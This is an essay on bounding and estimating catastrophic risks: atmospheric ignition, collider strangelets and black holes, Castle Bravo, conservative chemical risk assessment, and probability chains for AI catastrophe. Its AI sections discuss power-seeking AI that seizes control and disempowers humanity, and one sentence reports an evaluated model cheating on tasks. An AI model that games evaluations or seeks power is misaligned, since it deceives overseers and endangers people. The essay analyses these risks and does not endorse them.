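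Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees) losses were only about 1.6 times gains. The physicists called this disquieting. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than any then under consideration. In a fireball that large, escaping radiation would cool the air further by taking energy from the hot electrons it collided with, a process called Compton scattering.

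The gains are proportional to the target area. If the physicists had assumed 4 barns instead of 2, the lowest ratio would have been 0.8, and this part of the calculation would no longer have ruled out a fire. It also wouldn't have shown that the air could burn, because 4 barns would have exaggerated the target area even more than 2 did.

They thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and even less likely that it would spread without limit. But they noted a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way than the one they had modelled. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called for more work.

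Exaggerating the target area protects the conclusion against an error in that value, but not against a form of burning that the calculation leaves out. The physicists could only judge such burning to be improbable.

### Compton's three in a million

In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly lower.

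Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced Compton's figure. The Los Alamos report gives no probability of catastrophe and no way to derive one. Its factor of 1.6 is the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. Turning that into a probability would require estimating how likely it was that the true target area exceeded the assumed one, or that the air could burn in some other way. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

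The figure suggests how much risk Compton found acceptable. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average. He may have accepted that in a war against Nazi Germany. But his figure is not evidence about the physics, and people who quote it as the official estimate of the risk are mistaken.

### Letting nature run the experiment

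Half a century later, physicists faced a similar question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine on Long Island that smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the controversy to a letter in which the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm fears that the collider would create black holes. He dismissed those fears, then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might make strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster was also implausible, but the press took up the story.

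Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, a type of particle absent from ordinary nuclei. A dangerous one would have to be stable enough to last, small enough for a collision to produce, and negatively charged. It would then attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and attract another. If nothing stopped this, it could eventually convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

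Brookhaven, the laboratory that owns RHIC, commissioned a safety review. In it, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mainly on theory. For example, they estimated how often a strangelet might assemble itself from the debris of a collision. Experiments at lower energies suggested that the probability falls to 0.02 of its previous value for each extra proton or neutron, and they estimated a further factor of 0.2 for each unit of strangeness. A small dangerous strangelet might need 18 more protons or neutrons than a deuteron (a nucleus with one of each, which collisions produce readily) and 22 units of strangeness:

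0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making such a strangelet would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Even this was a deliberate overestimate, because they assumed that the assembled particles would always reorganise themselves into a strangelet.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing collisions like those in particle colliders for billions of years. This record is evidence that depends less on theory. If N collisions have happened without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably below about 1/N, and the chance over n new collisions is below about n/N.

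One fear was that a collision could tip empty space into a different state, destroying everything as the change spread at the speed of light. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached Earth by now. That gives a limit for RHIC of

2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

For strangelets, the Moon is a better detector, since it has an iron-rich surface, no atmosphere to shield it, and has plainly not turned into strange matter. But there is a complication. Two beams that meet head-on may leave a strangelet almost at rest, while a cosmic ray that hits the Moon would send it flying into the lunar soil, where other nuclei would probably smash it before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues therefore assumed that only one lunar strangelet in a million would count. The limit then depends on how closely a natural collision has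 to resemble one at RHIC:

| Lunar collisions that count as comparable | Effective number | Limit on disaster over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at a lower energy than RHIC's | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at the lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no limit) |

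Each more pessimistic assumption reduces the number of natural collisions that count, which weakens the limit. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously because they thought strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and iron was heavy enough to produce them. If the natural collisions must match RHIC's conditions exactly, the Moon provides no limit.

The limits are also weaker than they look. If the chance of disaster per collision were exactly 1/N, the Moon would still have had a 37% (1/e) chance of surviving. To bring that chance down to one in a million, an analyst has to raise each limit by a factor of about 14.

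Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, bounded the risk without relying on the Moon's survival. They assumed that strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC's energy, and only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, so that no strangelet formed on the Moon could survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Gas clouds would sweep up the resulting strangelets and collapse into stars, where a strangelet would set off something that looked like a supernova. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, they concluded that the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime had to be below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

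This argument has a loophole too. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports Kent's point that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. One made at RHIC would then have time to start consuming the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive until a star formed. Dar and colleagues admitted that people can always invent a special hypothesis to defeat such arguments. Jaffe and colleagues likewise wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

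They have a point, because the assumption that defeats the lunar argument is bizarre, the one that defeats the stellar argument is contrived, and neither makes a strangelet any more likely to appear on Long Island. But they also concede in their reply that the limit was never purely empirical. "The worst that physics allows" is a clear standard only if physicists agree on which assumptions break the laws of physics and which merely stretch them, and even in this case someone had to make that judgment.

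### Whether the limits were low enough

Kent's main complaint was about what the numbers meant. RHIC's defenders had described a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ as "safe and stringent". With a world population of 6 billion, it allows an average of up to

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion = 120 deaths

The weakest useful limit from the Moon, a probability of 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for instance through a radiation leak, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

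He stressed that these were limits rather than estimates, and that the true risk could well be zero. His test was whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the limit. If they wouldn't, the limit alone can't reassure them, though it might when combined with other arguments.

Some of the original claims were plainly wrong. Dar and colleagues said their limit showed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But if each ten-year run carried a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, running for that long would destroy the Earth once on average. The first version of the safety review described the same limit as 100 million times lower than safety required, which would make a near-certainty of destroying the planet acceptable. It also described the margin of error as comfortable even for limits as weak as 1 in 10,000. After Kent objected, its authors removed these remarks and said they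 would not judge what limit was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reauthorise the collider on the basis of the revised review.

To find a better standard, Kent turned to British rules for nuclear waste. They required operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until the chance of serious harm was below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If five people would die, scaling up to the whole population gives

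10⁻⁶ × 5 / 6 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

The limit from supernovae is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, about two million times higher than the standard allows. Kent also estimated that the Earth could support 10¹⁷ future lives (10 billion people at a time, living for 100 years each, over a billion years). Counting those lives would tighten the standard to about 10⁻²².

Defenders of RHIC could reply that the waste rules come from a field where spending more usually buys extra safety. Physicists can't lengthen the history of cosmic rays, so a standard of 10⁻²² might forbid an experiment whatever they did. Kent doubted that such standards were impossible to meet, because he thought further theoretical research, perhaps with cautious trial experiments, could have lowered the upper limits on the risk considerably. He also accepted that RHIC's benefits, including the small chance that its discoveries would one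 day save many lives, might justify some risk. But Kent seems right to fault the defenders for calling the risk negligible. Anyone who relies on the benefits has to say that the risk is worth taking, which is a different claim.

The public, as well as physicists, should help decide how large a risk an experiment may impose on everyone. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help agree on a limit on that risk well before the experiment began.

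### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and put the maximum at 8, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb produced 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses.

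*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the usual explanation for the extra energy. The fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers supposedly counted on lithium-6 and neglected lithium-7. But fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and release tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, so lithium-7 is said to have provided most of the extra energy.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. Modern Los Alamos computer codes show that lithium-7 did not add very much to Bravo's yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. The explanation does fit some of the evidence. In March 1954 a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium in one reaction, and by July the laboratory's estimate for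 the whole process was more than six times higher. The designers did treat lithium-7 crudely, but that wasn't why they were wrong by a factor of two. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the calculations, perhaps in how they modeled materials under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, whereas the physicists who studied the atmosphere were trying to find a figure higher than any possible value. A true bound on Bravo's yield would have started from the energy released if all the fuel burned, however unlikely that was. It would have been a poor prediction, but it would have held despite a mistake about lithium or about materials under pressure. People deciding how far to clear the surrounding ocean needed such a bound. The upper figure of 8 megatons, which looked like a limit, depended on the same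 understanding of the bomb as the best guess, so the same mistake made both too low.

The revised history also strengthens Ord and colleagues' argument. They used Bravo to show that experts can overlook a serious error when the stakes are high, and their own account of the error now appears to be wrong.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the overall probability is

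P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the reader's probability would barely change, but halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it by almost half.

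When a report puts a risk close to zero, doubt about its argument nearly always pushes the probability up, because an error that made the report too pessimistic could have overstated the risk only slightly. The correction matters much less for moderate risks, since adding one in a million to a 10% risk barely changes it.

How often are apparently sound arguments flawed? Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of medical research which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do. Many errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. Physicists may be more careful, but the supernova argument for RHIC took around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance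 of error, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

It helps to look for errors in the theory, the model and the calculation separately. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the arithmetic has a 99.9% chance of being correct. The argument then has a 98.8% chance of being sound, and most of the doubt concerns the model, so checking the arithmetic again would help very little. In the atmospheric calculation, the possibility of a less simple kind of burning was a doubt about the model, and exaggerating the target area further could not have removed it.

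The argument from cosmic rays had a flaw of this sort. If collisions did destroy planets, observers would exist only on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC began running. They corrected for the effect and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

The correction also undermines very small probabilities offered as reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. That figure may be correct if the argument behind it is sound, but anyone who allows even a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious flaw can't believe the overall probability is that low, unless they think a disaster would be almost as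 unlikely if the argument were flawed.

The hardest part to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion, which allows a probability of disaster of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They think it overly bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be treated as settling the question.

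They may have been too demanding here. Someone who finds a mistake in a proof of safety should go back to what she would have believed without the proof, which may still be that disaster is very unlikely. A strangelet would be dangerous only if several things were true, and physicists consider each of them improbable. If there were four independent conditions, each with a 1% chance, the chance of disaster without any argument from cosmic rays would be 10⁻⁸. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in that argument, the second term would be 10⁻¹¹. But one mistake about how quarks behave could make several of the conditions more likely at once, so multiplying their probabilities may give too low a figure.

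A better way to reduce the second term is to find another argument that doesn't depend on the first argument. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this in defending the LHC against concerns about black holes, in an analysis that Ord and colleagues praise. Several theories imply that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, a black hole made by a cosmic ray should usually carry an electric charge, so the Earth or a star would stop it, and the survival of those bodies is evidence of safety. If black holes can instead be both neutral and stable, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

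Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail and disaster follows is 10⁻⁹. If the second argument fails 10% of the time when the first does, that probability is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher. Kent warned that theory and observation are not independent in these cases, because physicists need theory to work out what the observations imply.

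*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) partly answers Betz's worry about disasters that nobody has thought of, because its reasoning from observation would also apply to other exotic phenomena. If cosmic rays have already caused the same collisions many times, the survival of stars and planets is evidence against unknown dangers as well as known ones, provided that those dangers would have had effects that astronomers can see.

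The correction applies to the work of Ord and colleagues as well. They consider a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The probability in the first example would then be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still about a hundred times the report's own figure. They also deny that their argument forbids everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out, as they do in Hansson's test of alternative effects.

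### Where there is no theory to bound

The physicists who studied the atmosphere knew they had to compare energy gained with energy lost, and they could set an upper limit on the quantity they hadn't measured. Nobody can do the same for advanced AI. Researchers know how much computing power developers use to train a model, but they have no accepted theory of how much would be enough for an AI that could seize control, or of what such an AI would want. Known physics also allows machines far more powerful than today's. If designers assume the worst that physics permits, as in Yudkowsky's table of conservative assumptions, disaster follows easily. That may be a good reason to design with care, but it doesn't bound the risk or show that disaster is likely.

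AI has no equivalent of cosmic rays either. Suppose developers had released 1,000 powerful models without a catastrophe. If the next model were just like the others, the record would limit its risk to roughly 1 in 1,000. With 8 billion people alive, that still allows 8 million expected deaths. The next model would probably also be more capable than the others, so the record might not apply to it. Pessimistic measurements don't necessarily give an upper bound. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, it obtained a time horizon of "over 270 hours", which is a lower bound.

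Narrower bounds may still be possible. An AI that can only adjust a building's heating can't do more harm than the heating can. An engineer can work out the highest temperature the boiler could produce and install a mechanical cut-off below the dangerous level, without knowing anything about the AI's goals. However, if the AI is capable enough to find a route to the building's other systems, the engineer has bounded only the harm it can do through the boiler.

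Without a bound, people have to rely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials behind them when they warned of disaster. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and analysts often have to derive them from experts' qualitative assessments. Somebody still has to choose what to do, and doing nothing is one of the choices. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

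The correction for flawed arguments therefore works differently for AI. Suppose an analyst's argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed. If she would put the chance at 2% without it, her overall figure is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

If she would put it at 40% without the argument, the overall figure is 19%. Admitting that the experts may be wrong almost always raises the estimated risk from a collider, but it can raise or lower the estimate for AI. So "we might be mistaken" is not by itself a reason for more or less caution about AI.

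## Combining several cautious assumptions

Exaggerating every uncertain quantity at once is sound in a bounding argument, like the one about igniting the atmosphere. It doesn't work for estimating how large a risk is, because multiplying the exaggerated figures together also multiplies the exaggerations.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) described this problem for toxic chemicals in *The Perils of Prudence*. Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an analyst uses twice the expected value for each. Her estimate is then 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. Each doubling may look sensible, and an official who sees only the final figure may not realise that she made five.

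The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made cautious choices at almost every stage when it assessed chemicals that might cause cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples include these:

| Question | Cautious assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How long will people use a new dye? | 40 years | More than three times the average life of such dyes |
| How does pollution spread from a factory? | Every site has weather as bad as Pittsburgh's | Estimates over 50% too high on average, according to the industry |
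| What human dose matches a mouse's dose? | Scale by surface area, not weight | About 13 times higher |
| How steep is the line through the animal results? | As steep as the data allow at 95% confidence | Usually two or three times higher |
| What happens far below the doses tested? | Risk falls only in proportion to the dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times higher than under other models |

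Scientists had little basis for choosing between surface area and weight, and no experiment could show which model was right at low doses. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried just two values for each of three factors, and their estimates of cancer risk varied by a factor of 35,000. The EPA's standard procedure would have produced an estimate at the top of that range.

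### When caution puts risks in the wrong order

If analysts overstated every risk by the same factor, officials could at least tell which risks were larger. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, where A is really twice as dangerous. Analysts overstate the risk from A by a factor of 2 and the risk from B by a factor of 10:

| Substance | True risk | Overstated by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
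| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 |

B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If A and B are rival pesticides and officials ban B, farmers who switch to A double the risk.

Analysts can easily cause this sort of reversal even when they follow the same rules for every chemical. If they always use the most sensitive animal, for example, they tend to overstate the risk more for a chemical that laboratories have tested on many species. The least understood risks also leave the most room for exaggeration. A factor of two seems like a large difference between estimates of how many lives air bags save, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely differ by a factor of 100.

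Their other reversal needs only one uncertain figure. Chemical A gives a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer each year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone who looks only at the upper figures will choose A. But the overall risk from B is

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

which is half the risk from A. Disliking risk is no reason to choose A, because the possible outcomes are the same with both chemicals: the person either gets cancer or doesn't.

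The argument is less straightforward for a whole population. If a million people use A, about 100 will get cancer each year. If they use B, there is a 5% chance of about 1,000 cancers, which gives an average of 50. (Nichols and Zeckhauser's figures are ten times lower, apparently by mistake.) Some people would still choose A because its worst case is smaller. Nichols and Zeckhauser are very sceptical that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

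Human extinction is a harder case. An event that will certainly kill 800 million of the world's 8 billion people causes more deaths on average than a 5% chance of killing everyone, which averages 400 million. But only the second could end humanity, so someone who cares about future generations may reasonably think it worse. They should then assign a larger loss to extinction without changing the 5% probability.

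### Finkel's reply

By the end of the 1980s, cautious risk assessment had many critics, and Finkel (1989) answered them as a group in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* He accepted that uneven caution can lead analysts to rank risks in the wrong order. But he thought the critics exaggerated how much cautious assumptions compound, and ignored the places where analysts weren't cautious at all.

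Analysts often use a 95th percentile, a figure that the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Some critics reasoned that if five factors are all at their 95th percentiles, the product has only a 0.05⁵ chance of being too low, or about 1 in 3 million. But 1 in 3 million is the chance that all five figures are too low. The product can also be too low because one or two of them are much too low and the rest only slightly too high. For three factors, Finkel worked out that the product is at about the 99.8th percentile, which leaves a 1 in 500 chance that it is too low. By the same method, the chance for five factors is about 1 in 8,500. (This assumes that the factors are independent and equally uncertain, and that each true value is as likely to be ten times above its central estimate as ten times below.)

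So the critics were wrong by a factor of several hundred. Still, Nichols and Zeckhauser's point was that an analyst who wanted a 1 in 20 chance that her estimate was too low, and got 1 in 8,500, has been far more cautious than she intended.

Finkel also argued that an estimate can be very likely to be too high without being far above the average of the possibilities. Finkel cites a survey of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes in which the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre. Only about a fifth of the homes had more than that, because a few very high readings pulled the average up.

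The effect can be enormous when several uncertain factors multiply. Suppose there are three, and each could plausibly be 100 times higher or lower than its central estimate. If the median risk (the figure that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below) is 1 unit, the other summaries work out as follows:

| Summary of the same uncertainty | Risk |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 |
| 95th percentile of the overall risk | About 700 |
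| Mean, or expected value | About 2,800 |
| Product of three separate 95th percentiles | About 86,000 |

The product of the three cautious figures is about 30 times the mean, but the overall 95th percentile is only a quarter of the mean. Finkel was right that a figure can be unlikely to be too low and still understate the expected harm. This doesn't justify doubling the factors in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, because those factors were already expected values, so doubling them makes the result 32 times too high.

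Some of the standard assumptions weren't cautious. When researchers estimated the danger of vinyl chloride by drawing a straight line down from very high doses, they got a figure nine times lower than the one from low doses. Analysts commonly added separate risks together, but asbestos workers who smoked had more than three times the cancer rate that addition predicted. Assessments also usually left out some routes of exposure, such as breathing chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and treated everyone as equally susceptible.

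Researchers compared animal-based estimates with human data for 23 substances and found that they roughly agreed on average, with errors in both directions. This is evidence against systematic exaggeration, but the comparison covers only substances known to harm people, so it leaves out any chemical that causes cancer in rodents but not in humans. Finkel concedes that critics would raise this objection. He also mentions a protein, possibly unique to male rats, that may have led analysts to infer a cancer risk to people that did not exist.

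Another test involved the solvent methylene chloride. The EPA had cut its estimate of the danger by a factor of 8.8 after adopting a model with 46 biological quantities, each set at its best estimate. Two government scientists instead ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The 95th percentile of their results was about 1.5 times the EPA's original estimate and more than ten times the new one. Each run mixed high values with low ones, so the higher figure didn't come from combining cautious assumptions. Using only best estimates had hidden most of the uncertainty.

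Neither side could show that risk assessment as a whole was too cautious or not cautious enough. But the degree of caution clearly varied from one chemical to another, which is enough to rank risks in the wrong order.

### Chains of probabilities for AI catastrophe

People who estimate the risk from AI often multiply too, but they multiply probabilities. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

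| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some AI in use does seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
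| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's original probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He described the original figures as unstable and subjective, and asked readers not to rely on them heavily.

Small changes at each step make a large difference to the answer. If all six probabilities were 60%, their product would be about 5%, compared with 26% if they were all 80% and 53% if they were all 90%. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. An analyst afraid of missing a danger and one afraid of sounding alarmist could each make adjustments that look trivial and end up with answers that differ by a factor of more than six.

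Unlike an exposure figure in a chemical assessment, which can be too high by any factor, a probability cannot exceed 100%. Each step added to a chain of probabilities therefore either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Yudkowsky has warned of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which people make an event look unlikely by breaking it into many stages. Carlsmith cites the warning and lists three ways his own method could mislead.

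First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 5%. But the real chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 27%

If the first five steps have happened, alignment is almost certainly hard, so the sixth should be assigned a probability of about 90%. An analyst who still gives it 60% has ignored the evidence the first five would provide.

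People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can reach a combined probability of at most 53% with six steps. If she splits each step in two, that maximum falls to 28%, although nothing about AI has changed.

The third problem is that catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Scientists might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, for example, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, if the step probabilities are right.

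These are good reasons to check a chain, but they don't show that its answer is too low. Some events require many things to happen, and a forecaster who guesses the final probability directly may overlook that. Carlsmith tried to guard against these biases by restating his argument with fewer steps, and by restating it in terms of what would have to happen for humanity to be fine. Adding a little to the probability of every step would be a poor correction, because nobody could tell how much had been added in total.

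Whether we list the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival can matter as much as the probabilities we give them. Some researchers, such as Nate Soares, think that many things must go right for humanity to survive. If six things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 74%. Moderate doubt about every step therefore makes catastrophe look likely, whereas it makes catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version, which lists the steps to catastrophe.

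### The median and the mean

Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that people overestimate the danger because they ignore their uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions were based on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that advanced AI would be built. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied together a randomly chosen answer to each question. In about half of them, the risk was below 3%. The geometric mean, which gives very low figures much more influence than an ordinary average does, was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low.

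In a chain of probabilities, high answers don't make up for low ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% doesn't raise that. A single low answer is enough to make the product small, and with several questions there is a good chance that at least one answer will be low.

All of that is correct, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. Suppose there are two steps, and the right figure for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median and geometric mean are both 9%, but their ordinary mean is

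(1% + 9% + 9% + 81%) / 4 = 25%

Someone who doesn't know which of the four is right should assign catastrophe a 25% probability, which is also the product of the two steps' averages (50% × 50%).

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* confirms this with a computer model of Carlsmith's chain. As the modellers added uncertainty to his six estimates, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. They also note that the effect reverses if the chain lists the steps needed for survival instead. In the two-step example, the median chance of survival would be 9%, so the median chance of catastrophe would be 91%. Being less sure of the facts can't make catastrophe both much less likely and much more likely.

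Bates borrowed the method from a study of why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. It works there because the study estimated how likely humanity is to be alone, which depends on how uncertain the number of civilisations is. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has 10 billion civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of finding none. For AI, the question is how likely a catastrophe is. If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 20% or zero, the risk before the toss would be 10%, the average of the two.

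The difference could change a decision. The regulator choosing whether to let a technology proceed, restrict it or halt it should restrict it once the probability of danger exceeds about 2.8%. If she used 1.6%, she would let it proceed. If the right figure was 18.7%, letting it proceed would lose 187 units on average, compared with 72 for restricting it.

Bates has a stronger case for recommending research into whether the risk is high or low. The mean alone can't show how useful such research might be. In about 5% of the simulations the risk was 50% or more, so a study that could distinguish those cases from the low-risk ones would be very valuable to the regulator.

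The survey also provides some evidence that multiplying may have understated the risk. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. One possible reason is that people who gave a high probability for one step tended to do so for others, which multiplying the averages ignores. But the error could equally be in the direct estimates.

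### Being cautious once

Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report the range of possible risks and how likely each figure is, and officials to base most decisions on the expected value. Suppose scientists think a chemical has a 90% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1.9 in 100,000

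This is about a fifth of the cautious figure but nearly twice the most likely one, so using it still takes the bad possibility into account.

Officials can be as cautious as they like when they decide what to do, without exaggerating the probability of a disaster. A homeowner may pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although her expected loss is only $100. She pays extra because losing the house would be terrible, and she doesn't have to pretend that a fire is more likely than it is. In the same way, a regulator who thinks a missed danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm can act on a probability of 0.1%. If her scientists have already inflated that probability, she will be cautious twice without knowing it. Or she may learn that they always exaggerate and start to discount their figures, perhaps by too much.

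This would prevent the reversal between substances A and B. If their expected risks are 2 and 1, a regulator who wants a fivefold margin can multiply both by five, and A's risk will still be twice B's.

Finkel also wants analysts to report the whole distribution (every possible value of the risk, with its probability), but he distrusts averages of rival theories. He points out that a half chance of winning a loaf of bread is not the same as half a loaf, and that no chemical is halfway between having a safe dose and not having one. The average also depends on the weights that experts give to each theory, which encourages interested parties to promote weak theories to move it. The EPA once proposed cutting its estimate for dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by a factor of 17, partly because the new figure was near the middle of the range given by two conflicting models.

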